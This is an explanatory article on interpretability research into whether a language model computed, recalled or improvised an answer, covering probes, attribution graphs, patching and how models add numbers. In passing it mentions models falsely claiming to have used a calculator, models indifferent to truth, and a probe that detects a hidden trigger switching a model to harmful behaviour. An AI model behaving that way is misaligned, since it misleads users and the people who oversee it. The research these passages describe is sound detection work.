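# Internal signs of whether a language model computed, recalled or improvised its answer

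## How a language model produces an answer and how its internals are read

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time, and the text of an answer does not show how the model arrived at it. When a user asks for the product of two long numbers, a model may carry out the multiplication, reproduce a result from its training data, or improvise a number of about the right length. The answer sounds equally confident in each case, and models sometimes even report the output of a calculator they do not have. Checking the answer is of limited help, because a correct answer gives little reason to trust the model on the same problem with one digit changed if it was recalled, and no reason if it was a lucky guess.

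The model's internal activity between prompt and reply could show whether it computed, recalled or improvised its answer. Anyone who has the model's weights can record all of this activity, but the record is a huge set of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make sense of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Some of its methods show only that a piece of information is present in the model, while others show that the information affected the answer, which is a much stronger claim and harder to establish.

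### From prompt to probability

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" illustrates the process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and the model continued with "Austin".

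The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. This list is the starting value of a running state, one for each token position, and every layer changes the state by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running state the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it is just the original list plus everything the layers have added so far:

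state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention unit, or head, assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, combines information from their states in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the current state. Because attention can't draw on later positions, only the last position, here the word "is", has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to explain why computations that depend on the full input tend to occur there. Anything the model derives from "Dallas" must reach the last position before it can affect the next word.

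The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It spreads the state over a much larger set of artificial neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and converts the result back to the original size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a view of this step as a kind of memory lookup, in which each neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers when it responds to some pattern in the state. This is one reason researchers often look for stored facts in the MLP layers.

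After the last layer, the model turns the state at "is" into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits, called the logit margin, determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Austin" is 2 higher than the logit for "Houston", the model gives "Austin" about 7.4 (*e*²) times the probability. Researchers use the margin to track how a change inside the model shifts its preference between two answers, but a large margin doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer is true.

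A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An intermediate result can therefore stay inside a single pass or be written into the text. "Texas" may exist only as a pattern in the residual stream during the pass that produces "Austin". Or the model may first write "Dallas is in Texas", which later passes take as input. Such text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought.

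The two can run side by side, because attention in later passes draws on the internal states at earlier positions as well as the words. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found activity for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined. A model therefore doesn't always arrive at words in the order it writes them.

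### Probes

The cheapest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, meaning the internal numbers at a chosen layer and position. Researchers collect activations for many examples whose labels they already know, such as right and wrong answers, and train the classifier on them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

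score = w · h + b

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the score measures how far a state lies along that direction.

A probe that succeeds on fresh examples shows that a label can be recovered from the model's internal state, but this correlation doesn't establish that the model uses the information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that receives three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. The network computes *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*, each directly from the input. Its output copies the full sum and ignores the other two values. A probe would recover *i* + *j* without error, so an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network first adds *i* and *j* and then adds *k* to the result.

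A flexible probe can also mislead, because it may learn to do the task itself using information in the activations. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control with random labels. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

### Features, replacement models and attribution graphs

A probe can find only properties that researchers thought to look for. A more open-ended search has to break the state into parts, and single neurons make poor parts because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds a state as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder applies the same method to a step of the computation, predicting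 an MLP's output from its input, again with only a few features active at once.

People infer these labels from correlations and sometimes get them wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first labeled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct the mistake only because the task was arithmetic, so they could test the feature on every possible input.

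Their method replaces all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features. The result, called a replacement model, is an approximate copy with more readable parts. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The researchers use the copy to draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

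For the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features contributed to "Texas" features, which, along with "capital" features, contributed to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also report a shortcut to the answer that existed alongside this two-step route. A single output word can therefore have more than one origin, which makes it hard to assign each answer to a single category.

An attribution graph is a causal account of the replacement model and a hypothesis about the original model. The hypothesis is only as good as the match between the two models. On an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement produced the same top token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was demanding because it left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with over 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a much smaller model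 on the study's own prompts. Agreement in one setting is little guide to agreement in another, so a study that uses a replacement model needs to measure the match on its own task.

For the graph itself, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back in and hold the original attention weights fixed, which guarantees that the copy's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that two different mechanisms can give identical outputs on every test, so matching outputs cannot show that the readable parts of the copy correspond to anything in the original. Ameisen and colleagues concede this and check the correspondence by disturbing both models in the same way. One layer later the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over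 subsequent layers.

Holding attention fixed also leaves gaps in the graph. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the letter "B" to a feature that marks the correct option. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and their published cases come from those successes.

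### Interventions and causal tracing

To test whether some internal activity affects a model's output, researchers change that activity and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the second run's answer shifts toward the first's. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which copying a single MLP output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

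Causal tracing is a form of patching that uses a corrupted input. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher would record a normal run, then add enough random noise to the numbers for "Dallas" that the model no longer answers "Austin". The researcher would then repeat the noisy run while restoring one internal state from the normal run. If the model answers "Austin" again, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where that information travels.

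Lindsey and colleagues tested their graph by intervening on the original Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the "Texas" features helped produce the original answer, and much stronger evidence than the graph alone.

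Interventions can also show which parts of a probe's signal the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split its direction into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False margin was to them. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing features from both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers when 16 were removed and 27% when 54 were. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had some effect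 on the model's answers.

An intervention supports a causal claim only within limits. Adding noise to a part of the model or forcing it to zero can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so a changed answer may reflect the damage more than the part's role. An unchanged answer does not prove that the part played no role, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, as Ferrando and colleagues note.

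### Scoring a detector

In many studies, researchers turn an internal signal into a detector that scores each answer, and they need a way to report how well it works. Suppose a detector scores ten answers by how likely each is to be improvised, and four of them were improvised.

| Answer | Score | Improvised? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.80 | yes |
| C | 0.70 | no |
| D | 0.60 | yes |
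| E | 0.50 | no |
| F | 0.40 | no |
| G | 0.35 | yes |
| H | 0.30 | no |
| I | 0.20 | no |
| J | 0.10 | no |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen improvised answer scores higher than a randomly chosen other answer. Pairing each of the four improvised answers with each of the six others gives 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six others, D outscores five and G outscores three, so 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

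Acting on the scores requires choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector catches three of the four improvised answers and wrongly flags C. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, is one in six, or 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 also catches G, but the detector now wrongly flags C, E and F, and the rate rises to 50%. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because it measures how well the scores rank the answers, which does not depend on the threshold.

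A detector can achieve a high AUROC through correlation alone. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that reached an AUROC above 0.99 at detecting when a hidden trigger had switched a model to harmful behaviour, although the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Correlation may be enough for an alarm. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the target is. If 40 of 1,000 answers are improvised, a detector using the 0.55 threshold would, at the same rates, catch 30 of them and raise 160 false alarms.

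## Computed, recalled and improvised answers defined

Computed, recalled and improvised answers differ in what they depend on, that is, in which changes to the prompt or the model would change the answer.

A computed answer depends, through intermediate results, on the values that determine the right answer. If someone changes 47 + 38 to 48 + 38, a computed answer goes from 85 to 86. Intermediate results should matter in the same way. Suppose the right answer follows from the input in two steps:

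answer = g(h(input))

If a model computes its answer as g(h(input)), a new input should produce the correct answer for that input, and overwriting the intermediate result h(input) with another value *z* should produce g(*z*). One such test replaced the intermediate result "Texas" with "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which then answered "Sacramento". If the intermediate result appears in the written reasoning, editing the text is enough to run the same test.

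A recalled answer depends on an association stored in the weights between this particular subject or problem and this answer. "Honolulu" as Barack Obama's birthplace should survive a rewording of the question, and a model that never met the fact in training should produce it only by luck. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, restate an exact version of this idea from earlier work, under the name counterfactual memorisation:

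memorisation of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

The test requires retraining a model for every item of interest, which is far too expensive for large models.

An improvised answer depends only on the expected type, the format and general frequencies. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", although it has no stored facts about her. The likely answers would be about the same for another unknown name. Numbers have general frequencies too. In an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the last term of a sequence ending in 8.26 and gave the term before it, 1.81. When the sequence ended in 1.05, it answered correctly. *Benford's Curse* attributes the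 error to a bias toward smaller digits when the model is uncertain.

Answers based on surface cues are a borderline case. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling a fact about the author or only responding to a Swedish-sounding name. An answer based on the name alone counts as improvised, because the model would give the same answer for anyone with a similar name.

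High probability does not separate recall from improvisation. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" even if it has stored nothing about that sentence, simply because the name is a common placeholder. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh therefore compare two probabilities:

ratio = P(continuation | its own opening) / P(continuation | openings drawn at random from the training data)

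A high ratio suggests a link to this particular opening, and a low one suggests a phrase that is common everywhere. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that earlier criteria would label as memorised were statistically common. The ratio also agreed fairly well with counterfactual memorisation (a correlation of 0.71), though only on 50 passages and a small model. It is less suited to short factual answers, because an opening like "was born in the city of" makes every city more likely than a random opening does. Even "Portland" for Brenda Johnston would get a raised ratio. It would be fairer to compare against other questions that ask for a birthplace.

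### Why the difference is a matter of degree

An answer can involve more than one of these processes. The answer "Austin" to the Dallas prompt is largely computed, but both of its steps (Dallas is in Texas, and Austin is the capital of Texas) are recalled facts.

The mixture can also be visible in a model's outputs, when calculation, memory and general frequencies all affect its accuracy on a single task. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 write out its steps while decoding words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy generally fell as the number of places to count increased, which is what an error-prone calculation would produce. But it jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most counting and is also by far the most common shift online, where forums use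 it to hide spoilers. Accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the correct output was as text, from nonsense strings to common words.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a similar gradation across tasks. They split some of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, into components and removed those that matter little on average across many texts, though they may matter a lot for a few. The edited model could reproduce only 3–16% of the passages it had memorised word for word. Its scores were 66–74% of the original model's on arithmetic-heavy maths, 74–86% on factual questions without a source text, and 95–106% on logic. These are averages over whole benchmarks, so they can't be used to classify any single answer, but they give little support to a clean split between memory and reasoning.

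### Process and correctness

Each way of answering can produce a right or a wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | 47 + 38 = 85 | 47 + 38 = 75, because the model dropped the carry |
| Recalled | Barack Obama was born in Honolulu | Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that training texts often mention alongside him |
| Improvised | Adam Doe was born in London, and by chance he was | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland |

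The Chicago answer comes from Cheang and colleagues. It is false, but it counts as recalled because it rests on a stored association with Obama. Even a detector that perfectly separated recall from improvisation would not flag it.

### Confidence, honesty and bullshit

A model is confident when it puts most of its probability on one answer, and it can do that for reasons unrelated to calculation. It may confidently answer "John Doe" because the phrase is common, or "Chicago" because the association is strong. A model can also be unsure of a sum that it is working out.

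Speakers are honest when they say what they believe. Someone who sincerely repeats a false fact is honest, and so is someone who guesses and admits it. The definitions of computed, recalled and improvised answers don't depend on whether language models have beliefs in this sense.

Improvisation is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005; first published in 1986) argues that honest people and liars both pay attention to the facts, since a liar has to think he knows the truth to lead others away from it. The bullshitter doesn't care what the facts are and hides his indifference, though what he says may still be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, whose fault is "not what it is like, but how it was made". He also thought that people can't avoid bullshit when they have to talk about something they know nothing about, which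 is roughly the position of a chatbot that has to name Brenda Johnston's birthplace.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the idea to the chatbot's output in general. They define soft bullshit as requiring only indifference to the truth, and hard bullshit as also requiring an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of a model's indifference to truth and reports that it tends to be higher after training on human ratings of answers.

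These claims are about a model's general attitude to truth, whereas improvisation is a property of a single answer. A system with no concern for truth could still add 47 and 38 correctly by carrying the one. A student who says "London, but I'm guessing" is improvising but is open about it.

### Hard cases

Damaging whatever produces 56 can help show whether a model computes or recalls 7 × 8. If only 7 × 8 fails, the model was recalling it. If most other products fail too, they share a mechanism, and "computed" is the better word. Merullo and colleagues badly hurt a model's arithmetic by removing weights, but they can't tell whether the model had memorised individual problems or exact arithmetic relies on narrowly specialised weights. Changing an operand can't distinguish recall from computation, because a model that had stored every one-digit product separately would also answer 63 for 7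 × 9. A model can also recall 7 × 8 as one step of a long multiplication and still compute the final product.

A wrong sum can still be a computed answer if it changes with the operands. For example, a model that drops the carry gets 75 for 47 + 38 and 76 for 48 + 38. Other errors are harder to classify. Merullo and colleagues gave their edited model a problem about three flocks of sheep. It correctly worked out flocks of 20, 80 and 160, as the original model had, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This one printed example isn't enough to tell whether the model added wrongly or just wrote a plausible round number. Starting with 30 sheep would help to decide, because the correct total would rise by 130, to 390, and a faulty addition should rise by about as much.

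A lucky guess still counts as improvised. If a model is asked where a stranger comes from and correctly answers "London", that one answer doesn't reveal that it guessed. Asking about many strangers does, because a model that always answers "London" will be right about as often as strangers come from London.

A single label may not fit a whole answer, as in 412 × 389 = 160,268. Rounding both numbers to 400 gives 160,000, which happens to have the correct first three digits. The last digit requires only 2 × 9 = 18. The two digits in between are much harder because they also depend on carries from the digits to their right. The tens digit depends on three single-digit products and the hundreds digit on six. A model could compute the first three digits, with or without the last, and improvise the rest. The result would look precise and be within half a percent of the correct answer.

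Researchers can check whether a model computed its answer by testing each digit separately. Changing 412 to 413 makes the product 160,657, so the hundreds digit should change from 2 to 6 and the tens digit from 6 to 5. If they don't change with the operands, the model was not computing them. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, ran a version of this test on two small transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. They swapped one operand digit at a time and recorded how the logits of each answer digit changed. One model was trained with written intermediate steps that the researchers gradually removed. It got every product right, and each answer digit depended on the operand digits it should. The other was trained only on problems and answers. It got fewer than 1% of products right, and its middle digits lacked some of the necessary dependencies,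 although it had learned the digits at both ends.

Which digits a model gets right varies with its training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiplication. Accuracy was over 95% on the first and last digits but fell to roughly 10% in the middle, no better than picking digits at random. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested Llama 2 without such training on 592 × 392 = 232,064. It was confident and correct about the first digit, probably because it internally does something equivalent to 600 × 400. But it gave the final 4, which needs only 2 × 2, in just 20% or so of samples. Deng and colleagues conclude that their models learned shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit, not the multiplication algorithm. The last digit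 can still be called computed, since the model's answer depends on exactly the two input digits that determine it, but a correct last digit is weak evidence about the digits before it.

### The labelling problem

Researchers need examples of each kind of answer to train or test a detector. Nobody can directly observe how a model arrived at an answer, so every study relies on indirect evidence, which can be misleading.

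Correctness is the easiest label to collect, but it groups lucky guesses and answers based on surface cues with recall, and it counts a careful calculation with one slip as a failure. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 facts that researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on cues such as the sound of a name, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

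A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may know the answer, but consistency alone isn't enough to show this. Saynova and colleagues use consistency as one criterion for their PRISM labels. Using invented names of people who do not exist, they still collected more than 8,000 completions from GPT-2 XL that stayed the same across rewordings. A surface cue that is present in every wording can produce the same answer each time. A consistency test can also miss real recall when a model has stored a fact in one particular wording.

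Popularity, usually measured by views of a subject's Wikipedia page, is a proxy for how often the subject appeared in training. It works better for groups than for single answers. Among the most popular subjects that Cheang and colleagues tested on Llama 3 8B, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were errors that drew on an association with the subject, and 34% were errors with no strong dependence on the subject.

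Intervening on a model gives more direct evidence of how it produced an answer, but can't always identify the process. Cheang and colleagues sort wrong answers by how much the output changes when they block attention to the subject's name. As they acknowledge, the answers they label association-driven depend heavily on that attention because of how they were sorted. Blocking attention to the name also removes any cue in its sound, so a large effect could reflect either knowledge of Astrid Lindgren or a guess based on her Swedish-sounding name.

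Studies of memorised text have a similar problem. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses simple rules to sort passages that models reproduce exactly, for instance by separating predictable templates from other text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained classifiers to recover those labels from a model's attention weights. The classifiers did poorly on one class, passages that the model had supposedly memorised after seeing them only a few times. A simpler scheme, which separates passages the model could mostly guess from the prompt from those it had to recall, matched the attention weights much better. But Dentan and colleagues chose that scheme because it matched, so the good fit is weak evidence that its labels describe how the model produced the passages.

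Researchers can label answers as computed or recalled most securely when they control the model's training. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on addition problems and gave 5% of them false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, in which every digit differs from the true sum of 5485. A model can produce such an answer only by memorising it. Yet when the researchers read the intermediate layers as if they were the final one, the first digit of the true sum ranked first in about half of these cases midway through the network. By the last layer, the memorised digit had replaced it almost every time. The true sum was present inside the model but did not decide the answer. Recall was not independent of computation, however. In a second task, models answered questions such as who is the crush of Adam's mentor, again with some false answers to memorise.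 Erasing the mentor's identity from the model's internal state made it less likely to give even the memorised false answer, which in principle it could have stored without identifying the mentor.

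## What arithmetic looks like inside a language model

If a model's answer depends on an intermediate result inside the model, that is evidence that the model calculated the answer. The absence of a stored answer doesn't show this. The activity that represents the intermediate result should also appear in many different problems, because a pattern that occurs only for 36 + 59 might be part of a memory of that one sum.

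Small sums are a good place to look for signs of how a model reached its answer, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones activate a given part of the model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. The graph starts from features for the last digit, exact value and rough size of each number, then splits into parallel paths.

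When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" feed a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature that responds to this combination, which feeds features for sums that end in 5. Both paths feed features for sums that end in 95, and the model writes 95. A further path of intermediate precision also contributes.

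This method doesn't need a carry. The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and only 95 is within 5 of the estimate. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit is enough to identify the right answer.

Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature, because it acts like one entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature's activity is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, and the feature is active if the total is above zero. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum equal to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But if *f* is the activity before the threshold, then

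f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither equals 5. A model can't get from the separate numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step, so it needs something in between.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of chosen features in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The wrong answers are therefore weak evidence. It matters more that the paths could be disrupted separately. Reversing the rough-size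 features weakened the size path and did not affect the last-digit path.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active even in text without a plus sign. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where an observation began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. Counting from 1959, volume 36 falls in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The table requires adding 6 and 39, while the citation requires adding 36 and 59, so the feature does not belong to a memory of a single problem.

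### Heuristics and rotations

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mixture of rules by studying individual neurons. They tested four open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers raise the score of the correct answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic ability.

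Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when the two operands are identical. No single rule is enough to pick out 158, but many of them each raise its score slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models rely on neither a robust algorithm nor memorised problems.

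They checked this by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually did less damage to other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from many rules that fit a particular problem did far more harm than switching off the same number from rules that don't fit it. The models' mistakes were harder to explain. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

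Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 small sums correctly. In all three, the internal state for a number *a* was close to a combination of a straight line and four circles:

state for a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

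Here *C* is a fitted matrix, and *T* is how far one counts to go once around a circle. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix.

The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding their angles on a circle. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. With a period of 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

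To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's internal state with a helix approximation of the original number's state. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Inserting the original state raised it by 8.34, and inserting an approximation made with principal component analysis, a standard compression method, raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state. In GPT-J, they traced how attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position, how MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and how later MLPs turn it into an answer.

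This is strong evidence for the helix but weaker evidence for the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. The sum's helix also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together.

The heuristics and helix accounts are partly compatible, and both draw on evidence from GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that activates for sums ending in 5 follows a heuristic, but its activity can also be described as a position on the helix's circle with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues treat the helix as a complementary description of what they saw in Haiku, although some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a periodic pattern. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* reviewed this work in 2026 and still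 called a unified understanding of arithmetic an open problem.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether language models use the same neurons to solve arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words or as Python code. In three Llama 3 models, a small group of neurons mattered in all three formats, and removing it badly damaged arithmetic. The researchers also took problems that Llama 3 8B solved in words or code but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. However, many of the shared neurons respond to the result, so the copying may have supplied a finished answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the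 model represents results in the same way across formats than that it follows all the same steps to reach them.

None of these studies traces addition in a current frontier model. Llama 3 70B is the largest open model they cover, and Naganna and colleagues used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### Whether a bag of heuristics is a calculation

If addition is a collection of rough rules, it may not differ in kind from guessing, since guesses follow rules too. A model that makes up the cosine of a large number may favour values near 1 and −1 because they are the most common. A neuron that promotes every number from 150 to 180 seems to work in much the same way, so a correct sum could be just a guess based on more rules.

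But the rules for addition favour different answers when the operands change, unlike the rule about cosines, which favours the same values for every large number. If 59 becomes 58, Haiku's size estimate should barely change, but the last digit should change from 5 to 4, which is enough to turn 95 into 94. Children who add in columns also combine memorised single-digit sums with a few rules, and their answers count as computed, so an untidy mechanism doesn't rule out computation.

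This reply works only if the rules track the operands over a wide range of problems. The knockout experiments are better evidence of this than Llama 3.1 8B's 98% score, because removing the neurons for one rule impaired performance on many problems at once. The score is not enough by itself, since a large model could memorise 10,000 sums.

The reply is weaker where the rules stop working reliably. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model that Naganna and colleagues tested, solved 73% of multiplications with answers below 1,000 when the problems were written as Python code, but only 21% when they were written in ordinary symbols. Long numbers are a more basic problem, because a model that writes a sum from left to right has to work out carries from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet.

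Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, an open model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the incoming carry as a continuous quantity:

Φ = (sum of the next column) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + …

The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, and the columns to their right add up to 14 and 11. Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, the carry is 1, and the hundreds digit of the answer is 6. A small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.99 it can easily turn a carry of 1 into 2.

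The model's off-by-one errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number. A curve that assumes random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80). On that curve, the model gets the carry wrong about 42% of the time when Φ is 1.99 and almost never when it is 1.51. Errors in the column sums mattered less. When Wen and colleagues rebuilt the answer digits from probe readings, they got 87% right. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96%, compared with 90.5% for the true column sum.

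They also pushed the final layer's state from a typical "carry 1" state towards a typical "carry 2" state, and the output changed from 4 to 5. States near the boundary needed a smaller push. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the two typical states also differ in the digit the model is about to write, so the push may have changed that digit directly rather than through a carry.

If the noise account is right, the model only partly computes a digit near a threshold. It tracks the digits in the column, which narrows the answer to two neighbouring digits, but it chooses between them almost at random. Performance is worse in long multiplication, where the models that Deng and colleagues trained did no better than chance on the middle digits.

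### Whether models can report how they calculated

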